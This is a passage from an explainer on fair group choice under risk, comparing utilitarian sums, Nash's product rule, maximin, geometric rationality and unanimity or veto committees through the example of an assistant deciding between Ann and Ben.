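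Take λ = ½. In Diamond's example, a lottery that gives Ann the good with probability p then scores ½ + p(1−p):

| Ann's chance | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.5 |

The 25% and 75% lotteries tie, as mixture symmetry requires, and the fair toss is best.

A lottery can be best even when A and B aren't exactly tied. In the original example, where Ben's utility for B is only 0.9, A scores 0.5, B scores 0.405, C scores 0.27 and the fair toss scores 0.676. The best lottery gives Ann a 55% chance, because A is still somewhat better than B. Raising λ moves the best lottery further toward Ann, and once λ reaches 0.9 the group chooses A outright. So λ determines how large a difference in total utility must be to outweigh fair chances.

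Epstein and Segal also show that this function ranks options by the square of the average utility minus a multiple of the variance across people. These are expected utilities, so the variance measures inequality between people's prospects. Inequality of results does not affect the ranking, so "both or neither" scores 0.75, the same as the toss.

To use the quadratic function, the group has to know how well off Ann and Ben are on a common scale with a meaningful zero, whereas a weighted sum needs only a common unit. Suppose we move Ben's zero, so that going without the good counts as 1 for him and having it counts as 2. His preferences don't change, but A now gives the pair (1, 1), which scores 3, and B gives (0, 2), which scores 2, so they are no longer tied.

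Mixture symmetry is also less obvious outside Diamond's example. Consider a group that adds up the square roots of its members' expected utilities. It is indifferent between the pairs (4, 0) and (1, 1), which both score 2. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of (4, 0) and a one-third chance of (1, 1) gives expected utilities of (3, ⅓) and scores 2.31. Reversing the odds gives (2, ⅔) and scores 2.23. The group therefore favors randomizing but violates mixture symmetry. Epstein and Segal would object that a tie means the competing claims balance, so preferring one set of odds to its reverse is biased. This objection is convincing when the two options are mirror images, but much less so here, where only one option gives the members equal utility.

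They accept that any strictly quasi-concave function can express a concern for fair chances, so someone who agrees with Diamond need not accept the quadratic form. In *From equality to inequality*, Nzitat (2001) goes further and argues that "equal treatment of equals" has several meanings, each leading to its own welfare function, and that neither science nor ethics can establish which is best.

### A weaker form of procedural fairness

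Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, also start from Diamond's idea of a fair procedure, but they reach Harsanyi's conclusion. They use Harsanyi's impartial observer, who imagines having some chance of being each member of the group, and they don't assume independence for the observer or for anyone else. When two members disagree about two lotteries, their fairness condition requires any mixture of the lotteries to be at least as good as the one the observer likes less. It doesn't require the mixture to be strictly better, because Sen argued in 1977 that mixing isn't always an improvement.

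They then add source indifference, which means that the observer treats equivalent chances alike, whether they come from a real lottery over what the group does or an imaginary lottery over who the observer will be. Ma and Safra prove that these conditions, together with impartiality and respect for each member's preferences, imply that the observer is a utilitarian. Independence then holds for the observer and every member, although they do not assume it.

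In Diamond's example, source indifference removes the toss's advantage. If the group chooses A, the observer has a 50% chance of being Ann and getting the good. By source indifference, this is as good as being Ann for certain and facing a fair toss, and also as good as being Ben for certain and facing a fair toss. The toss is therefore equally good whether the observer turns out to be Ann or Ben, and it is exactly as good as A.

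Ma and Safra conclude that anyone who wants the toss to be strictly better must reject source indifference and value real lotteries above imaginary ones. This seems reasonable, because if the group chooses A, Ben has no chance of getting the good, and an observer's imagined chance of being Ann does not help him.

### Hasn't nature already tossed the coin?

In a 1975 article replying to Diamond, Harsanyi doubted that randomizing makes anything fairer, and added that even if it did, nature had already randomized. In a passage that Epstein and Segal quote, he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If lotteries are valuable in themselves, it might seem that we should also reshuffle everyone's genes at random, but few people would consider that an improvement.

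Epstein and Segal answer that their condition favors a lottery only between options that the group already considers equally good. Before anyone has genes, everyone has an equal claim to the best ones. After nature's lottery they no longer do, so the group need not be indifferent between the present distribution and a different one. They also turn the example against Harsanyi. Suppose surgeons could exchange organs between people without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, society could leave the loss where it fell, or it could pick a person at random and force them to swap. A utilitarian is indifferent between these policies. Under the quadratic rule, a second lottery makes things worse once the first has settled who bears the loss. (Whether a group can consistently stand by a toss after seeing the result is a separate problem.)

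This answers the example about genes well, but another of their cases is harder for them. The army must draft one of two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. A permanent rule of drafting the green-eyed person is also a lottery when viewed from before birth. Epstein and Segal accept this. Their conditions call for some lottery, not necessarily an artificial one, and their theory does not specify the moment from which we should count people's chances.

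Most people who favor a coin toss would call the green-eyes rule discrimination, even if nature assigned eye color at random. They presumably think both people should still have a chance when the army decides, or that the army shouldn't select people by an irrelevant trait. Neither view follows from a preference for equal probabilities alone.

### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

One can also accept Diamond's view of the toss and keep the independence axiom by denying that the toss is a mixture of A and B. The philosopher John Broome suggested that the fairness of an allocation should count as one of its features. "Ann gets the good after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ann gets the good outright".

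Suppose losing after a fair toss is worth 0.2 to the loser, while losing without a chance is still worth 0. The toss now leads to either (1, 0.2) or (0.2, 1), each of which totals 1.2, compared with 1 for option A. A group that adds utilities therefore prefers the toss to A. This preference doesn't violate independence, because the toss is just as good as each of its two possible outcomes.

Karni makes a related proposal, in which people have preferences about whole procedures for allocating the good. In one example, Ann's utility for a procedure that gives her the good with probability p is √p, and Ben's is √(1−p). The total, again a sum of square roots, is 1 for A, 1 for B and about 1.41 for the fair toss. If we define outcomes by who gets the good, a group that maximizes this total violates independence. If we count each procedure as a separate outcome, the same group satisfies the axiom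 and follows Harsanyi's weighted-sum rule, though it still chooses between A, B and the toss in the same way.

But Karni must instead give up the assumption that only the final probabilities matter. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce who gets the ticket, or toss it in front of them. The odds are the same, but Karni treats the private toss as a lottery between two one-sided procedures and the public toss as a single fair one. The mother may then prefer the public toss. This makes sense if it matters that people can see they had a fair chance. If only having the chance matters, as it did for Diamond, the private toss is just as fair.

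The two theories also differ on whether fairness matters to individuals or only to the group. Karni imagines three patients with equal claims to one kidney. One procedure gives them chances of 40%, 60% and 0%, and another gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. In Epstein and Segal's theory, the first patient should be indifferent, since their chance is 40% either way. Only the group prefers the second procedure, which scores 0.83 against 0.74 for the first when λ is ½. Karni thinks the first patient may also prefer the second procedure because it treats the other two more fairly, and notes that researchers could test this.

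If fairness counts only through members' preferences, though, how much it counts depends on their attitudes. Suppose Ben has grown up expecting nothing and doesn't mind losing without having had a chance to win. His utilities then give the group no reason to toss the coin, although he may be the person who most needs the toss.

### What is left of the axiom?

According to Karni, Broome himself noticed a problem with putting fairness into outcomes. Whether Ben's loss is fair depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so fairness may not be a feature of the result. This causes trouble because expected utility theory requires preferences over every lottery on the set of outcomes. If "Ann wins after a fair toss" is an outcome, there must be a lottery that gives it with probability 1. But if Ann was certain to win, the toss wasn't fair. The group would have to rank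 impossible options, and no choice could show how it ranks them.

Redescribing outcomes can also make the axiom rule out almost nothing. Suppose that winning with a 50% chance and winning with a 60% chance count as different outcomes. Every lottery between Ann and Ben then has its own pair of outcomes, and independence doesn't restrict how a group ranks these lotteries. The group could rank a 37% chance for Ann best and a 38% chance worst. The quadratic rule violates independence in its usual form but is far more restrictive, since it requires a 50% chance to be best in Diamond's example and a 25% chance to be exactly as good as a 75% chance. The Allais pattern would also satisfy independence if winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 counted as a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

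So there has to be a limit on redescription. A natural limit is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference is a good reason to prefer one of them. The axiom then still constrains preferences in many cases. If Ann is choosing a vacation for herself and has no reason to care how she picks it, the axiom forbids her to prefer a coin toss between two destinations to both of them.

In Diamond's example, however, we can't tell what the outcomes are until we decide whether losing after a fair chance is better than losing without one, and independence can't settle that. If it is better, preferring the toss satisfies the axiom, at least for the options that are possible. If it isn't, there was no reason to want the toss. The designer of Ann and Ben's assistant has to make this decision when choosing what goes into the utility function. An expected utility maximizer whose function depends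 only on who gets the good can never strictly prefer the toss to both A and B, but one whose function also depends on the procedure can.

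## Nash bargaining, maximin and other fair rules

Nash had already derived the product version of Epstein and Segal's rule in 1950, without assuming anything about fair chances. He asked what two people would agree to if they could cooperate in several ways and either could refuse. For Ann and Ben, with the original numbers, his answer is a coin toss. Several later rules keep some of his conditions and drop others, and they give the same answer or a similar one.

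### Nash's conditions

Nash imagined two bargainers who are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. They can agree on any lottery over the available options. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists the conditions on their agreement in modern form:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible lottery is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
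- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set of feasible utilities unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of someone's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that were not chosen doesn't change the agreement.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the lotteries that leave nobody below the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest product of gains,

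(U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the two people's expected utilities and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

For Ann and Ben, the first three conditions are enough to determine the solution. Their feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). Dividing Ben's utilities by 0.9 makes the triangle symmetric, so Ann and Ben must gain equally, and the only Pareto optimal point with equal gains is (0.5, 0.5). In the original units this is (0.5, 0.45), which is the result of a fair coin toss between A and B.

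The general case needs the fourth condition. We can choose units so that the lottery with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. Then no feasible pair of gains adds up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. The menu therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric menu on which gains add up to at most 2. On that larger menu, Pareto optimality and symmetry require (1, 1). Deleting the extra options doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the agreement on the original menu.

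In these units, Nash's agreement maximizes both the sum of the gains and the smaller gain, so it would satisfy a utilitarian and an egalitarian. But the units depend on the menu, so Nash's rule is not a weighted sum with fixed weights.

Nash's example is a trade between Bill and Jack, who have nine goods between them and no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum of utilities in these units would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which raises the total from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56.

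Nash meant his rule to describe what such bargainers would do, and later work supports that description. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns making offers. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as the two become more patient, their agreement approaches the one Nash's rule selects. An assistant that chooses for Ann and Ben needs a rule for what it should choose. For that purpose, the symmetry condition has to represent equal treatment rather than equal bargaining skill, and each of the other conditions needs a moral defense too.

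### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The fourth condition is the most disputed. For example, an assistant might have a compromise worth 0.75 to both Ann and Ben, whose utilities each run from 0 to 1. The product rule selects this compromise. If an option worth 1 to Ann and 0.7 to Ben is then added, the product rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so the rule switches to it. Ben ends up with less, although the assistant has lost no options and the most Ann could get is still 1.

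Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, ruled this out by replacing the independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, which requires that adding options not hurt one person if the other person's best possible result stays the same. Together with Nash's other three conditions, individual monotonicity allows only one rule for two people. The rule gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as it can. In the example with the new option, both get about 0.77, from a lottery with a 77% chance of the new option and a 23% chance of Ben's favorite.

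In the original example, Ann's largest possible gain is 1 and Ben's is 0.9. The fair toss gives each of them half of their largest gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same result as Nash's.

The weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that it depends on best cases that nobody will choose. If a regulation ruled out every lottery worth more than 0.5 to Ann, the fair toss would still be allowed, and the product rule would still pick it. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would now measure Ann's gain against a maximum of 0.5 and cut her chance of A to one third.

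### Maximin and leximin

Maximin makes the smallest gain as large as possible. If the assistant applies it to expected utilities, it gives A a probability p at which Ann and Ben expect the same:

p = 0.9(1 − p), so p = 9/19, or about 47%.

Ben gets the slightly higher chance because his prize is worth less on the shared scale. Under maximin, adding options never hurts anyone. This guarantee is stronger than the one under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

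If two options are equally good for the worst-off person, leximin breaks the tie by comparing them for the next worst-off, and so on. Maximin ranks gains of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) equally, while leximin ranks the second pair higher. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) uses this idea to extend the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to larger groups.

| Rule | Choice | Ann expects | Ben expects |
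|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | A | 1 | 0 |
| Product rule | 50% A, 50% B | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% A, 50% B | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Maximin or leximin over expectations | 47% A, 53% B | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses to place the product between the other two. For n people it is

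((U₁ʳ + … + Uₙʳ)/n)^(1/r).

At r = 1 this is the average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, and as r goes to negative infinity it approaches the minimum. For Ann and Ben, the best chance of A is 100% at r = 1, 72% at r = 0.9, 53% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 0. So even a slight aversion to unequal prospects makes the assistant randomize.

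### How the product rule breaks the axiom

The product rule breaks the independence axiom by scoring the toss at 0.225 and both of its results at 0. It can also reverse the order of two options when each is mixed half and half with B. C scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and A scores 0, so the rule ranks C above A. The mixture of C and B gives expected utilities of (0.15, 0.6) and scores 0.09, but the mixture of A and B is the toss, which scores 0.225 and so ranks higher. Under the independence axiom, mixing both options with B could not have changed their order.

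A group can also violate the independence axiom under rules that don't multiply utilities. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, study rules that pick exactly one combination of utilities from every convex menu. They show that such a rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives exactly when its choices maximize some group preference relation. If a rule for two people satisfies this condition and is also Pareto optimal and continuous, a strictly quasi-concave function represents that relation, as in Epstein and Segal's theory, so the group violates the independence axiom.

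The weighted-sum rule avoids the violation because it doesn't always give a single answer. When the frontier is a straight line whose slope matches the rule's weights, every point on it ties. Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is easily confused with the independence axiom, helps to produce the violation. It makes two bargainers behave like one decision-maker, but that decision-maker can't satisfy expected utility theory if it must always settle on a single compromise. With three or more people, Peters and Wakker found that the same conditions don't rule out cycles, in which the group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

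### Expectations first or last

The product rule takes expectations and then multiplies. The expected-product rule multiplies the gains within each outcome and then takes the expectation. Maximin can likewise use the minimum of the expected gains or the expected value of the minimum gain. The order decides which principle the rule violates:

| | A | B | C | Toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
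| Product of expected gains | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| Expected product | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Minimum of expected gains | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The expected-product rule gives each outcome a fixed number and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. This is expected utility theory, so the rule obeys the independence axiom. But it picks C over the toss, even though the toss would give Ann 0.5 instead of 0.3 and Ben 0.45 instead of 0.3. The expected-minimum rule has the same defect.

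Taking expectations before applying the minimum or the product avoids ex ante inefficiency but violates independence. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) shows that when people are assigned to places by lottery, a lottery with the highest product of expected gains is always efficient ex ante, meaning that no other lottery would help someone without hurting someone else. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum satisfies both independence and the ex ante Pareto principle. It is also the only rule discussed here that gives the same result whether expectations are taken before or after combining.

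For two people, a single term separates the two products:

E[u₁u₂] = E[u₁]E[u₂] + Cov(u₁, u₂).

The covariance measures whether the two people tend to do well together. In the toss, one wins exactly when the other loses, so the covariance is −0.225 and cancels the whole product. If Ann and Ben each had a separate coin and a separate prize, the covariance would be 0 and the order wouldn't matter. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses this fact for agents who hold independent lotteries.

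The expected-product rule therefore favors lotteries in which people do well or badly together. In Diamond's example, it scores "both or neither" at 0.5 and the toss at 0. The product rule scores each at 0.25, because each person's chances are the same in the two lotteries.

The same issue arises with costs. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares taking expectations before and after the maximum when choosing where to build a facility. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a one-mile street. Building in the middle leaves each of them half a mile away. Tossing a coin between the two ends gives each the same expected distance, but one of them will certainly be a mile away. Someone who minimizes the largest expected distance is indifferent between these options, while someone who minimizes the expected largest distance builds in the middle.

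Ann and Ben know the odds of the toss and would each accept them, so an assistant acting for both needs a reason to overrule them and choose C, such as harm that inequality does to other people. One argument for C is that they agree on the toss only because neither knows who will lose, and the loser will afterwards wish that the assistant had picked C. But this is true of anyone who takes a good bet and loses, so it is not enough to justify overruling them.

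Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, trace the whole disagreement between the sum and maximin to uncertainty. In their example, two researchers must choose between working in a laboratory or a café, and their utilities depend on the weather. Suppose the laboratory is always worth 0.3 to each, while the café is worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and the weather determines which. If the weather is known, maximin picks the laboratory, whether it is sunny or rainy. But if sun and rain are equally likely, the café has an expected value of 0.5 for each researcher, so maximin applied to expected values picks the café.

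A rule that adds utilities can't switch in this way. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that the sum and maximin both meet four conditions: they always pick something, treat people alike, respect unanimity and are continuous. A rule that meets these conditions must be the sum if any option it chooses whatever the weather is still chosen when only the probabilities are known. It must be maximin if this requirement applies instead to worst cases, where each person's utility for an option is replaced with the lower of its two possible values.

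Much earlier, Roger Myerson proved a related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). He showed that a Pareto optimal rule must be utilitarian if it is linear, meaning that it makes no difference whether the group settles its plans before or after uncertainty is resolved. A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody expects to lose by settling early. A rule that satisfies concavity, Pareto optimality and the independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Nash's rule is neither, so under it someone will sometimes expect to do better by waiting.

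### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agents, has made the best-known recent case for multiplying. In *Geometric Rationality* (2022), he uses "geometric rationality" to mean a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize geometric expectations. A geometric expectation is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability (*The Geometric Expectation*). For an equal chance of 1 or 100, the ordinary expectation is 50.5 and the geometric expectation is 10.

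Garrabrant also gives a precise definition for preferences over lotteries. Take a collection of utility functions uᵢ with values between 0 and 1, and give them weights wᵢ that add up to 1. A decision-maker is geometrically rational if, for some such collection, it ranks every lottery L by

G(L) = (E_L[u₁])^w₁ × (E_L[u₂])^w₂ × … × (E_L[uₙ])^wₙ.

E_L is the ordinary expectation over the outcomes of L, and the geometric expectation is over the utility functions, which can belong to different people or to different sub-agents of one person. With a single utility function, the definition reduces to expected utility theory. With equal weights and a disagreement point of 0, it ranks lotteries in the same order as Nash's product. A and B score 0, and the toss scores √0.225, or about 0.474.

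Unequal weights produce unequal chances in the best lottery. If Ann's weight is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3, A gets a 70% chance. Kıbrıs notes that dropping the symmetry requirement from Nash's rule leaves weighted products of this kind.

The definition is also similar to Harsanyi's use of an impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of the group they will be, except that Garrabrant takes a geometric average over the possible identities instead of an ordinary one. The geometric average treats uncertainty about who one is differently from uncertainty about what will happen, so it violates the source indifference that Ma and Safra used to derive utilitarianism.

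Garrabrant counts Kelly betting as another example of geometric rationality. Kelly betting chooses how much of one's money to stake on a bet by maximizing the geometric expectation of wealth. A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* considered a coin toss for a prize of either 1 cent or $100. For someone who has $1,000, the geometric expectation of wealth after the toss is about $1,048.81, slightly below the ordinary expectation of about $1,050.

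But Kelly betting takes the geometric expectation over outcomes, which is expected utility theory with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function, so it obeys the independence axiom. A Kelly bettor is cautious about risk but always likes at least one of two prizes as much as a coin toss between them. If Ann and Ben's assistant took geometric expectations over outcomes as well as over people, the toss would score 0 because each person might get nothing, and the assistant would pick C. The case for Kelly betting therefore doesn't support violating independence. Garrabrant defends the violation separately, using the example of a couple choosing a city, where the main question is whether someone could exploit them.

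### Units and disagreement points

Unlike a weighted sum, which needs only a common unit, the product needs only a zero for each person. Maximin needs both.

Scale invariance is an advantage when nobody knows how to compare people's utilities. If the assistant doubles all of Ben's numbers, the equal sum switches from A to B. Maximin moves the other way and cuts Ben's chance from 53% to 36%, since he now seems to get more from winning. The product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still give a fair toss. According to *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, scale invariance also helps in training AI systems because engineers don't have to tune the relative scales of different rewards.

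Parties can still gain under the product rule by misrepresenting their preferences. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both are risk-neutral, the rule sets the tariff at 0.5. If the country's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, which makes the country more cautious about risk, the tariff falls to 0.33. Both sides therefore do better by pretending to be less cautious than they are.

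Scale invariance also hides how much each person has at stake. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, considers bargains in which one person gets a prize, the other gets one, or neither does. Attitudes to risk then make no difference, because each person wants the highest chance of their own prize. Nash's rule gives them equal chances, even if Ann's prize is a house and Ben's is a hat. That is a reasonable prediction of a bargain between equals who can't make side payments, but it is a much less attractive rule for an assistant that knows a house is worth far more than a hat.

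The disagreement point causes more trouble. If Ann could get 0.2 without Ben's cooperation, the product rule would raise her chance of A from 50% to 60%. People with better alternatives get more, which is realistic for a negotiation but may be unfair if the alternatives reflect wealth or a willingness to make threats. But if Ben could get 0.1 by himself, the equal sum, which ignores the disagreement point, would still pick A and leave him worse off than if he had refused to take part.

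An assistant that was never the subject of a negotiation may have no natural disagreement point. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* uses a random assignment as the baseline. A random choice among A, B and C would be worth about 0.43 to Ann and 0.4 to Ben. With that baseline, the product rule would give A a 49% chance.

Lowering the baseline can change the product rule's answer. If failing to agree were worth −1 to each person, the best lottery would give A a 56% chance. At −9, the product rule would pick A outright, as the equal sum does. When everyone is far above the baseline, a further gain of 1 changes each factor by only a small percentage, so the product behaves almost like a sum. Whether the product rule recommends a lottery therefore depends on a zero point that the designer may have to choose.

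### Which compromises people endorse

Garrabrant suggests that evolution inclined people toward geometric rationality. The most direct evidence on whether people prefer products to sums comes from Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They asked US adults to advise a local health department by picking the "best compromise" from three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

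In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Maximizing the sum selects the second proposal, and maximizing the product selects the third. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios from the amounts 1, 51 and 101, and found that the two rules disagreed in 162 of them. They tested some of these, with and without charts. One chart showed each proposal's total as an area, and another showed its product as a volume.

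Without charts, participants chose the product's answer in 116 of 216 responses and the sum's answer in 37. Random guessing would have given 72 for each. With charts, they chose the product's answer in 145 to 165 of 216 responses and the sum's in 24 to 38, even though one of the charts was designed to suit the sum. The charts also seem to have helped people understand the task. When the two rules agreed, participants chose the shared answer in 56 of 132 responses without charts and in 85 to 100 with them.

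Participants also favored the product over maximin. Moore and colleagues then compared the product with a sum minus a penalty for inequality, and participants favored the product at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed.

This is good evidence that people don't simply add up the benefits they see, but weaker evidence that they don't add utilities. The first $50 off a medical bill may matter more to someone than the second. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, so participants who added up benefits with diminishing value could have given the same answers. Asking for a "compromise" may also have steered them toward the middle option. The outcome of every proposal was certain, so the study didn't test whether people would toss a coin between two proposals, the case in which the product rule violates the independence axiom.

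Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models. The most capable one tested, a 2023 version of GPT-4, favored the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But on the scenarios built from 1, 51 and 101, it beat chance in only one of four conditions when the two rules agreed. Its apparent preference for the product may therefore not reflect a consistent rule. Smaller models performed closer to chance.

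## Groups that keep their members' preferences separate

The sum, the product and the minimum each turn Ann's and Ben's preferences into a single ranking of every lottery. A group can also do without a single ranking. It can rank options only where its members agree, settle disagreements by a procedure such as a vote, or follow norms that everyone has accepted. This avoids choosing between Harsanyi and Nash, but it leaves open what the assistant should do when Ann wants A and Ben wants B.

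### Ranking by unanimity

Under the unanimity rule, a group finds L at least as good as M exactly when every member's expected utility is at least as high under L. The assistant therefore prefers the coin toss to C, because the toss gives both Ann and Ben higher expected utility. The assistant can't compare A with B, or the toss with either of them.

This rule satisfies the independence axiom. Mixing L and M with the same lottery N changes the difference between a member's expected utilities from Uᵢ(L) − Uᵢ(M) to

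p[Uᵢ(L) − Uᵢ(M)],

which has the same sign. Members who agreed before the mixing still agree afterwards, and members who disagreed still disagree. The group gives up completeness instead. It also needs continuity in a different form, because there may be no mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries that every member finds exactly as good as the middle one.

Robert Aumann studied expected utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent any preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. Lottery L is at least as good as lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected value. A group that ranks lotteries by unanimous agreement has preferences of the same form, so the preferences of a single person who can't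 decide between two careers may have the same formal structure as those of a committee.

Being unable to compare A and B is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose B improves a little, so that Ben would get 0.95 instead of 0.9. An assistant that had been indifferent would now prefer B. An assistant that follows unanimity still can't compare the two, because Ann still prefers A.

The unanimity rule has the advantage of needing no common scale, so doubling Ben's utilities or moving their zero doesn't change which options it accepts. It excludes C and other inefficient options but accepts every lottery between A and B. It therefore allows the coin toss that Diamond's supporters favor but doesn't require it, and the assistant may equally well give Ann the prize every time.

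Incomplete preferences also make it less obvious how to compare gambles. Suppose A⁺ is A with an extra 0.1 for Ben, and B⁺ is B with an extra 0.1 for Ann. One gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives B⁺ on heads and A⁺ on tails. However the coin lands, the group can't compare the two results. But the second gamble offers a better version of each outcome with the same probability, and raises the pair of expected utilities from (0.5, 0.45) to (0.55, 0.5). *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires preferring the second gamble in such cases. The unanimity rule also favors it, as long as the group applies the rule to expected utilities and not separately to each result.

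### Members who are unsure themselves

A group's members may have incomplete preferences. Suppose Ann can't decide whether C is worth 0.3 to her, 0.6, or something in between, so she can't compare it with the coin toss, which is worth 0.5. Ben still prefers the toss. The usual Pareto principle doesn't rank the two options for the group, since Ann doesn't share Ben's preference.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that Ann and Ben do agree in one respect, since neither considers C at least as good as the toss. Their Pareto* principle requires that if no member considers L at least as good as M, the group must not either.

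This closes a gap in an earlier extension of Harsanyi's theorem. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that under the usual Pareto principle, each of the group's utility functions must be a weighted sum of functions that its members find plausible. But the group may ignore some of those functions. For example, an assistant could decide on Ann's behalf that C is worth 0.6 to her and give her twice Ben's weight. It would then choose C, which scores 2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, over the toss, which scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.45.

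Pareto* rules this out. Kurata and Nakamura prove that Pareto* holds exactly when, for every way of picking one plausible utility function from each member, some weighted sum of those picks is among the group's own functions. They assume that all the functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes, such as C and no agreement in this example. The assistant must now leave some comparisons open, as Ann does, unless it gives her no weight.

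However, when Ann and Ben both have complete preferences, the two Pareto principles allow the group to use either a single weighted sum or the unanimity rule. These principles show how a group should treat its members' own hesitation, but not whether disagreement between confident members is a reason for the group to hesitate.

### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same structure to the parts of a single decision-maker in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. If offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, they always keep the one they have. No utility function describes this, because they aren't indifferent between the two but have no fixed preference either. The behavior does fit a committee of two sub-agents, one that wants pepperoni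 and one that wants mushroom, where each vetoes any change that makes it worse off.

Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that have no cycles. We can plot the options in a space with one dimension per sub-agent, so that one option is better than another exactly when it is higher in every dimension. The order dimension is the smallest number of dimensions for which this works, and it is finite if there are finitely many options.

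Nobody can exploit such a committee through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a loss for any member. Wentworth's main real-world example was financial markets. Traders accept only deals that benefit them, so the market as a whole has no preference between different distributions of wealth, and its later behavior depends on which distribution it happened to reach. He suggested that human minds may work similarly.

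The outcome a veto committee reaches depends heavily on where it starts and the order in which offers arrive. Suppose Ann and Ben start with no agreement and approve any change that doesn't make them worse off. If A is offered first, they accept it, since Ann gains and Ben loses nothing, and Ann then vetoes every alternative. If B is offered first, they accept it and Ben vetoes every alternative. If C is offered first, they accept it and later switch to the coin toss. This dependence may be harmless in a market, but an assistant acting for two people would need a reason to let the first offer determine the outcome.

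### Can a committee gain by completing its ranking?

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that sub-agents would agree to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with an example in which they share a pizza:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
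|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore end up with mushroom if they hold it when the last offer is anchovy, and with anchovy if they hold it when the last offer is pepperoni. Both would be better off on average if they ended up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

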